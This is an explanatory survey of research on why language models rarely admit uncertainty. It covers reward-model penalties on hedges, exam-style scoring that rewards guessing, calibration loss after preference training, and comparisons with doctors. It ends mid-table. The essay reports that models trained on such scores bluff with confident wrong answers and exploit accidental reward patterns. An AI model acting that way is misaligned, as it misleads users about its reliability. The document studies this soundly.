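Wu's experiment meets the fourth requirement for inheritance by showing that changing the training signal changes the model, at least for this kind of text. A few hundred short replies changed how often a model admitted ignorance without much changing what it knew. But the incapable versions were no better at judging their own knowledge. They declined to answer questions they could answer, which is the opposite of the fault people complain about in chatbots.

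It would be natural to infer that confident expert writing makes models overconfident in the same way. There are several reasons why it might not:

- **The comparison was between opposite beliefs.** Wu and colleagues compared the incapable versions with the capable ones, and not with the original model, when they measured abstention. Self-doubting text may have raised it, self-assured text may have lowered it, or both. Only the second effect would resemble what expert writing is supposed to do.
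- **The replies were in the model's own voice.** The team presented the same sentences in other ways and measured how strongly the model then favoured the trained belief on a questionnaire. In Llama-3.1-8B, the belief gained 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. A journal article is someone else's writing too, and much less personal than any of these.
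- **Every reply in a set expressed the same belief.** When the researchers mixed in replies from other beliefs, the effect became less specific to the one they were aiming for. Pretraining text mixes confident experts with hesitant ones, and both with everybody else.

Expert writing could affect a model more or less strongly than the replies affected Wu's models. Experts have written far more than 343 sentences, but a model trains on their writing early and mixed with other text, while Wu's models trained on the replies last and on their own.

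Another result suggests that the models had already learned from ordinary pretraining how self-doubting people behave. In three of four models, the researchers could increase abstention by describing the belief in the prompt, with no extra training, so those models must already have associated feeling incapable with answering "I don't know". They presumably also associate other kinds of speaker with other habits, such as experts with giving answers. If so, how readily the finished assistant admits uncertainty depends on which kind of speaker it resembles, and pretraining alone doesn't determine that.

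A direct test of the expert route would train two copies of the same untrained model on identical medical text, except that one copy's text would have its hedges removed or some honest admissions of ignorance added. If the copies then differed in how often they abstained on questions they couldn't answer, the text would be responsible. Neither TracVC nor Wu's experiment does this. Pretraining text also may not be the main cause, because research that Ulmer and colleagues review found a weaker preference for boosters over hedges in models not yet trained on people's choices between answers.

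## What human raters and reward models teach

Language models seem to become less willing to hedge when developers train them on people's choices between answers. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia game with Marvin, also compared models from different stages of training. The models used more hedges than boosters before training on such choices, and more boosters than hedges afterward.

Raters' choices affect the assistant only through a reward model. A bias against expressing uncertainty could therefore start with the raters, but the reward model or the training that follows could also create or worsen it.

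### How the models of 2023 expressed confidence

Zhou and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They worded the request in 49 ways, for about 125,000 queries in all. When they simply asked the question, only about 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. That rose to 16% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 65% when they asked the models to say how certain they were.

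Excluding the plain request, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% contained a hedge. Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges, but two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2-7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges.

Answers with a booster such as "I'm certain" were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with a hedge and an expected 75% for random guessing. The wording therefore carried some information, but anyone who took the boosters literally would have been misled nearly half the time.

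These models are long out of date, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. The comparison between training stages is more useful because it is evidence about the cause. In the GPT-3 family, the team tested a base model (one with pretraining only), a version trained on example answers, and a version trained on both example answers and human choices. Only the last used more boosters than hedges. But OpenAI may have changed other things between versions. The LLaMA-2 comparison is even weaker evidence because it compared base models with chat models that had been through both kinds of post-training.

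### A slight bias in the ratings and a large one in the scores

Zhou and colleagues then examined a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, along with four collections of choices on which it had trained.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |
| Booster | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Neither | not given | not given | 4.03 |

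The raters did not favour boosters, which were slightly more common in the texts they rejected. They were only mildly biased against hedges, rejecting texts with a hedge about 53% of the time (5.02 ÷ (5.02 + 4.47)).

The reward model's scores imply a far stronger bias. Plain answers scored 5.89 points higher than hedged ones, and the standard formula for reward models (known as the Bradley–Terry model) turns that gap into a probability of preferring the plain answer:

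1 ÷ (1 + e^−5.89) ≈ 0.997

To reproduce the 53% in the ratings, the gap would have to be only about 0.12, or a fiftieth of its actual size.

The two measurements aren't fully comparable. The rated texts differed in many ways besides hedging, so a good answer could win despite a hedge. The reward model scored openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities, apparently without naming a city, and it may score complete answers differently. One of the four collections has "Synthetic" in its name, so some of the choices may not have come from people.

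Answers with boosters scored 3.2 points below plain answers, even though Marvin's players relied on both about equally. This reward model seems to have penalized any comment on confidence, which would help explain why finished models so rarely include one unprompted.

### How a slight preference can grow

Reward models can exaggerate the tendencies in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In the training data for the study's four reward models, people chose an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. The team then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked answers with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their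 choices), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36).

Hedging is not one of the five features, so this is only evidence that such exaggeration happens. The result for vagueness is still relevant, because the reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did. A vague answer avoids commitment without admitting doubt, so a reward model that penalizes "I'm not sure" but rewards vagueness could teach an assistant to be evasive instead of candid.

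The training that follows can increase the bias again, because it looks for high-scoring answers and doesn't try to match how often raters chose each kind. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty and two answers are otherwise equal, the assistant that best balances score against penalty has:

new odds of plain over hedged = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

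If the starting model is equally likely to give a hedged or an unhedged answer and β is 0.1, a score gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the unhedged answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Hedged answers then fall from 50% to about 23%. A gap of 5.89 would practically eliminate them. So even a reward model that reproduced the raters' slight bias exactly could make an assistant hedge much less.

Inconsistent ratings may make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging contradictory choices creates accidental patterns in the reward, which the assistant learns to exploit.

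### Hedging in newer reward models

Better reward models have not solved the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They took questions from four benchmarks and worded each answer either directly ("The answer is ...") or with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). Ideally, a reward model that can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones would rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

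The reward models generally scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major leaderboard of reward models, did so 99.3% of the time on maths questions. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was the Allen Institute's model on a set of questions with plausible distractors, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

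Hedging the correct answer also made the five models score it above a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points (range 9.4 to 30.6). An assistant trained on such scores would sometimes get a higher reward for a confident mistake than for a correct answer with an honest hedge.

The OpenAssistant model had the smallest drop, partly because it already often failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the benchmark. This bias is clear, but far below the 99.7% implied by the model's scores for unfinished sentences. The three Skywork models had a stronger bias, at 76% to 99%.

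Fein and colleagues also found a way to remove much of the bias without retraining the reward model:

1. **Record the activations.** They run the reward model on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and record its activations (the internal numbers it computes) in the last layer at the end of each answer.
2. **Find the direction of hedging.** They subtract the average activations for the direct answers from the average for the hedged ones. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a direction, *p*.
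3. **Remove that direction.** For each new answer with activations *h*, they subtract the part that lies along *p* before the model computes its score:

   new *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

Afterwards, hedging a correct answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Before the change, most models preferred direct answers whether or not they could identify the correct one. After it, they mostly preferred a direct correct answer when they ranked it above the wrong ones, and a hedged version when they did not. Their activations evidently contained useful information about uncertainty that the penalty on hedges had masked.

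Removing too much can destroy that information. In a related test, the team added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether each model gave higher scores to more confident labels on questions it could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the directions linked to these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing 1.5 times as much reduced it to nearly zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even the standard amount lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

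The experiment doesn't show where the penalty came from, because the researchers did not examine the human choices behind these reward models. They also did not train an assistant on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether the correction would make an assistant more candid.

### How an assertive tone hides mistakes from raters

The slight bias in Zhou's counts may understate how much tone affects raters, because the counts cover only particular phrases. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of whole answers by giving models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The tasks included summarizing news articles and explaining how to do things. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, marked their errors and judged how assertive they were. The researchers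 also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal tone, but the researchers counted fewer. Raters like these would overestimate a confident model's accuracy.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, so the two shared about 46% of their variation. This correlation doesn't isolate raters' preference for confidence, because the cautious instruction told models to answer as if they were "unfamiliar with the topic", which made some answers worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. A rater could reasonably mark this down for not answering the question.

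In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. If raters treat "I don't know" as a refusal, an assistant trained on their ratings would do better to guess than to abstain.

### Confidence before and after training on choices

Training on choices can also affect a model's internal confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, while finished assistants were often overconfident.

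Their explanation begins with pretraining. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by slightly lowering the probability of its most probable answers whenever it is 70% confident. Pretraining favours this kind of improvement, so a model that can tell how confident it is before it starts answering shouldn't stay overconfident for long.

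Training for high reward can make a model overconfident even if its raters have no objection to doubt. Suppose a model's most likely answer to a certain kind of question is right 60% of the time, and raters reward only correctness. The model then gets the most reward by always giving that answer. If its confidence is measured by how often 50 sampled answers agree, it would be 100% confident but right only 60% of the time. Poor internal calibration after such training is therefore weak evidence that a model inherited anything from people.

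Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a third version also trained on choices between answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found a similar decline in the calibration of LLaMA-2-70B's answer probabilities. They cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as earlier evidence that human feedback can harm calibration. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback, so a loss of knowledge wouldn't explain a loss of calibration.

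The decline isn't inevitable. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the finished Qwen3 models had better calibration and discrimination than their base versions at every size tested. Finished models also differ widely on medical questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 25% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on examples and choices. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at the same confidence.

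### Models that state their confidence when asked

The main finding of Tian and colleagues complicates the idea that human feedback teaches models to hide their doubt. They asked five assistants for an answer and the probability that it was correct, and compared this stated confidence with how often the model repeated the answer over ten attempts. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4:

| Questions | Confidence from repeated answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
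|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one with the highest probability. They took the idea from psychologists, who have found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

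Stated confidence sometimes did worse. On two of the three question sets, the confidence Claude 1 stated with a single guess was worse than the confidence estimated from its repeated answers. LLaMA-2's stated confidence had lower calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the trivia and science questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that, without calibration training, models' stated confidence clusters on a few values and separates right answers from wrong ones less well than their token probabilities do.

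Tian's comparison also doesn't show that human feedback improved the stated numbers, because it has none from before that training. But some trained assistants in that comparison could give a fairly informative estimate when asked, whereas Zhou's models rarely volunteered one. Human feedback may therefore have changed what assistants say unprompted more than what they can report on request.

### Who the raters are

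If raters teach models to avoid hedges, the models have inherited a human bias, but not necessarily an expert's. Hosking and colleagues recruited their raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required only that they be native English speakers with a perfect approval record. The study's "experts" were its three authors, not specialists in the subjects of the answers. OpenAI told the people comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 to judge whether a response was what the user would have wanted. If these raters, acting as an audience, preferred confident answers, their preference would resemble that of the students who liked the overconfident financial adviser, and it would not show how doctors feel about admitting doubt.

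Doctors might penalize hedged answers less than laypeople do, since the doctors in Ogden's survey were less troubled by "I don't know" than the patients were. Doctors could also catch medical errors that an assertive tone hides from other people. But they may also listen more to confident colleagues. Researchers could test this by showing doctors and laypeople the same medical answers in the four versions that Fein and colleagues used. If both groups marked down hedged correct answers equally, the bias would not be specific to either group.

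The instructions that raters receive matter too. Under the rating guide in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), raters judge whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness and give credit for pointing out exactly where the doubt lies. But raters can follow this guide only if they can tell whether the answer is correct.

Raters who can't tell which answer is better may still have to choose one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that forced choices hide raters' uncertainty and that time pressure makes them rely on superficial features. It recommends letting them answer "unsure" without penalty. Without that option, a rater who doesn't know which of two medical answers is right may pick the one that sounds more certain.

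## How exam-style scoring teaches guessing

Kalai and colleagues account for models' confident mistakes without appealing to experts' reluctance to admit uncertainty. They prove that pretraining produces errors even from flawless text, then explain why later training fails to remove them.

### How flawless text can still produce errors

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

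Their proof links two tasks: producing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, since researchers can count a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. For every model:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

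The fraction in brackets is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small. When both terms are small, the error rate is at least about twice the misjudgement rate. The factor of 2 makes sense for facts that follow no pattern, because someone who knows nothing about a person's birthday will misjudge about half the statements in the test but will almost always be wrong if they have to name a date.

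If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many never appear, and the model can only guess at those. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text mentions each one many times.

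The proof holds even if the training text includes plenty of "I don't know". But it is about errors, which a model can make without being overconfident. A model that gave all 365 dates equal probability would be perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. It would sound sure only because each answer gives a date without a hedge. Kalai and colleagues need the second half of their argument to explain why finished assistants are overconfident.

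### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose the test's designers want a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. They can deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, which makes the expected score from answering:

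*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With a penalty of 1, the expected score would be 0.2 points, so it should answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their paper in *Nature*. Both models answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, first with no mention of scoring and then after being told that only correct answers would count.

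| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite giving almost four times as many wrong answers. With it, GPT-5-mini answered about an additional 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Abstaining on those questions had been sensible, but it was also why GPT-5-mini scored below o4-mini on accuracy.

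### How leading benchmarks treat abstention

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included science exams such as GPQA, the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, in which a model's software fix either passes the tests or fails.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. But under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a bluff could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

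Ten benchmarks are a small selection, and some less prominent benchmarks outside it reward abstention. In one test of social bias, a model reads about a Christian and a Muslim leaving the scene of a bombing. The model is then asked who planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Scoring has changed a little since then. The *Nature* paper cites a "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. This score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The paper's survey describes the leaderboards as of June 2025, so it can't show whether they have changed since.

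Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four scored higher when the question stated a one-point penalty for errors. GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

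A student who bluffs only because wrong answers carry no penalty would stop once the penalty was high enough. These models abstained more as the penalty rose, but far less than it warranted. Either they overestimated their chances of being right, or training had given them a habit of answering that the instructions couldn't override.

The same experiment shows how judging models by accuracy alone could discourage developers from reducing guessing. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule stated, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its net score from 0.05 to 0.28.

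### What training on checkable answers does to abstention

A leaderboard influences a model only through the developers who read it. But when developers train a model on answers that a program can check, the scores change the model directly. If those scores are binary, we expect the training to make the model abstain less.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and gives the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The best models often answered such questions anyway, and on one medical set they almost never abstained. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

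The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. When one of them could reason at greater length, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed the same or fell. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer.

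This evidence about scoring is weaker than it looks because both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' worked solutions, and may have picked up from them the habit of always finishing with an answer. A better test in the same study used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention tended to rise after training on example answers and again after training on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell after training on checkable answers.

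In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition maths problems with known solutions. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply received no reward. After training, three of the models declined to answer at most 9% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets. The fourth declined 16% of one set and none of the other two.

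The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems altered to make them unsolvable, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the four models then declined 70% to 99% of the questions in each unanswerable set. The smallest model barely improved on maths. Accuracy on ordinary maths problems usually fell by a few points, though on one contest it fell by as much as 10.

Changing a small share of the marks therefore changed the models' behaviour a great deal, without changing who wrote the text they first learned from. But "I don't know" still earned nothing on a solvable problem that the model couldn't solve, so the models had much more reason to learn to spot faulty questions than to admit their own ignorance. One of the three sets was about facts instead of maths and contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored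 perfectly on it.

Penalties for errors don't automatically teach a model when to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on grade-school maths with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong answer. The model began with an accuracy of 70.1%, so answering everything should gain points on average if the penalty is below 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.3 points. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 2.9, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up declining at least 97% of the problems. Even at that higher penalty, answering gains points on average when the model is more than 90% sure, so a model that could tell its easy problems from its hard ones would have kept answering the easy ones. The evidence comes from only a few training runs of one small model.

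A comparison with people suggests that reasoning models didn't simply copy this fault from human behaviour. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, gave 83 people a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The people recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. The reasoning models also had a larger gap between answering well and abstaining well than the ordinary versions of the same models. However, the people weren't experts, and they had seen examples of both kinds of question and had to label each one as answerable or not, which is easier than raising the problem unprompted. The models were only warned that information might be missing.

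### Objections to the scoring account

The weakest step in Kalai and colleagues' argument is the claim that leaderboards shape the models companies release. They describe developers as optimizing for benchmark scores at every stage, which is plausible, but they don't test whether changing the benchmarks would change the released models. Their own example fits this claim poorly, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy. Companies can evidently choose to train for abstention without a change in the leaderboards.

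Exam-style scoring also can't be the only cause of overconfidence. Reward models give hedged answers lower scores even when no exam is involved, and raters who miss factual errors in assertive answers would reward confidence under any marking scheme.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. One of their proofs takes a list of all possible models and constructs a set of "true" answers that differs from each model's answers somewhere. Another uses problems that no computer program can solve in every case. Kalai and colleagues reply to such claims that a model can always abstain. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the proofs count any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, even an abstention. The proofs do establish that no model can answer everything correctly,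 but a model doesn't have to bluff when it can't answer. Mohsin and colleagues also blame binary grading for rewarding confident fabrication.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It leaves out hedges and treats a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose as equally bad. They also concede that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model that abstains properly when a test states the penalty for wrong answers might not do so in ordinary use.

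### Medical exams with a "don't know" option

Medical students answer nearly every multiple-choice question when wrong answers lose no marks, according to *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study from a Portuguese medical school. Dutch medical schools, by contrast, deducted marks for wrong answers on a "progress test" they used for many years. Students at every stage sat the same 200 questions, set at the level of a graduating doctor, and could choose a question mark instead of an answer and score zero. The schools wanted students to learn that they "cannot know everything", according to *The progress test of medicine*.

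The penalties were mild. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* gives the deduction for a wrong answer as 1 ÷ (number of options − 1), which is a third of a point on a question with four options. In Kalai's terms, that sets the confidence threshold for answering at 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore earns nothing on average, and a student who can rule out even one option should answer.

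Doctors chose "don't know" far more often than the scoring required. In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 337 Dutch radiology residents to two groups. Each resident took one set of 100 true-or-false questions with a "don't know" option and a one-point penalty for errors, then a matching set scored only on correct answers. The sets were swapped between the groups, so each set has results under both rules. When they had the option, residents chose "don't know" on 26% of one set and 30% of the other.

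The published averages also suggest that residents tended to skip questions they were less likely to get right. On the first set, residents who could skip questions got about 52.6% of all the questions right and 21.1% wrong, and skipped the rest. The group without that option got 65.4% right. If the two groups were equally able, the residents who could skip would have got about 49% of their skipped questions right. The same calculation for the second set gives 51%. On average, then, they would have done about as well as a coin toss on the questions they skipped, compared with more than 70% right on those they answered.

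On average, these doctors were willing to admit ignorance and did so on roughly the right questions. It probably helped that they were admitting it on an answer sheet instead of to a patient, and that they didn't need to pass the test to qualify. However, among residents with similar knowledge and training, those who chose "don't know" more often tended to score lower, which suggests that some were too cautious.

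Students were overcautious in the same way. Dutch schools introduced a new progress test without the question mark option in 2022, and *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,914 students who had taken both versions. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the new one, so many of the cautious students had evidently known more than their old scores suggested. The effect was about twice as large in the first year as in the fifth.

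The schools changed the test to measure knowledge more accurately, because the question mark option had mixed knowledge with willingness to take risks. Benchmark designers face a similar choice. A test that rewards abstention partly measures caution, which is a drawback for anyone who only wants to measure a model's knowledge. Removing the option to abstain doesn't always make scores more reliable, though. Among the radiology residents, Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.74 with "don't know" and 0.62 without it.

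### Whether exams are a form of inheritance

Many benchmarks imitate human exams, and people decide how to score all of them, so in a loose sense human institutions have passed on a habit of guessing to models. If Simpkin and Schwartzstein are right about how exams affect doctors, doctors and models learned to guess from the same kind of test.

Exam-style scoring would reward guessing however doctors felt about doubt, so a model that learns to guess this way hasn't inherited a human trait through text or ratings. Changing the scoring could remove the incentive without any change to medical writing, whereas more candid writing alone would leave it in place.

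Developers did not always copy an exam's scoring along with its questions. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that penalize errors or once did, including India's NEET medical entrance exam and the AMC, an American maths contest. Shi and colleagues trained their models partly on AMC problems, but the standard reward did not penalize wrong answers. MedMCQA, a benchmark made from Indian medical entrance exams, normally counts only correct answers. When *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used it for training, the researchers had to restore a penalty for wrong answers.

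## Whether models show the same pattern on medical questions

Most doctors in the calibration studies were somewhat overconfident, and their confidence was only slightly higher when they were right than when they were wrong. If models inherited their confidence from doctors, they should have the same two weaknesses. Exam-style scoring could also produce both, so finding them wouldn't prove inheritance, but a clear mismatch would count against it.

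### Doctors and models on the same cases

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* compared US dermatologists with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the same photographs, which members of the public had taken of their own skin in 2023. Both the dermatologists and the models listed up to three diagnoses for each case and rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5.

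Over 318 cases, the models' confidence averaged 3.0 to 3.2 across all the diagnoses they listed, compared with 2.65 for the dermatologists. The true gap may be wider, because second and third choices usually get lower ratings, which lowers the average. In a subset of 78 cases, the dermatologists listed three diagnoses only 26% of the time. If the models usually listed three, this effect lowered their averages more than the dermatologists'.

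The models hadn't earned the extra confidence. For the 78 cases, the researchers set aside one dermatologist at a time and checked whether that dermatologist's first diagnosis appeared on either colleague's list. It did 58% of the time. Working from the photographs alone, Gemini 3 Flash Preview managed 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 43% and GPT-4o-mini 34%. (Claude lost some ground because it used specific names that matched none of the dataset's labels.)

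The models' confidence in their first diagnosis barely varied and was almost unrelated to the dermatologists' confidence in theirs. The correlation was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to how hard a case is, so the models weren't necessarily wrong to differ. But if the models had learned dermatologists' doubts from their writing, they should have been less confident on roughly the same cases, and they weren't.

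Kim and colleagues also found that doctors and models struggle with different things. They wrote 100 questions designed to trap anyone who answers from habit. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner and has symptoms that would usually suggest a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain, so a bleed is impossible. Five doctors averaged 66% on the test. Among the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, DeepSeek-R1 did best with 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%.

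On 20 of the questions, most of the doctors were wrong. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on those 20 was 51%, almost the same as its overall score. They were apparently no harder for the model than the other questions, though 20 is too few to be sure.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that the models were overconfident, because they often repeated the same wrong answer over 15 attempts. This is weak evidence, because the researchers turned off the models' built-in randomness where they could, and changing a patient's age by a few days gives a model little reason to change its answer. Questions written to defeat habits will also make anyone with normally reliable habits look overconfident, as Meyer's harder cases may have done. The doctors gave no confidence ratings, so we can't tell from the study whether they were better calibrated than the models.

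Accuracy also depends on the choice of cases. o1 did worse than the doctors on Kim's questions, but according to the medical reference service epocrates, a study in *Science* found that it outperformed physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks. It put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of 143 published cases.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, used 750 questions from script concordance tests, which medical schools use to assess reasoning, to test how well models revise their judgments when given new information. Each question describes a patient, adds a piece of information, and asks how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment, as PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* explains. The models often did worse than senior residents, which AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical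 reasoning test* attributes to overconfidence.

ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* uses "overconfidence" in a different sense. McCoy concludes that the models gave trivial details too much weight and failed to update when a patient's information changed. The article also reports that some methods of tuning models to be "more helpful" made the overconfidence worse. If so, at least part of it came from post-training rather than from what doctors wrote.

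### Average confidence on exam questions

Most studies test models without also testing doctors, usually on exam questions. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. They worded each question three ways, making 1,965 in all. For each one, the models had to give four answer options confidence percentages that added up to 100. The table shows eight of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

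| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
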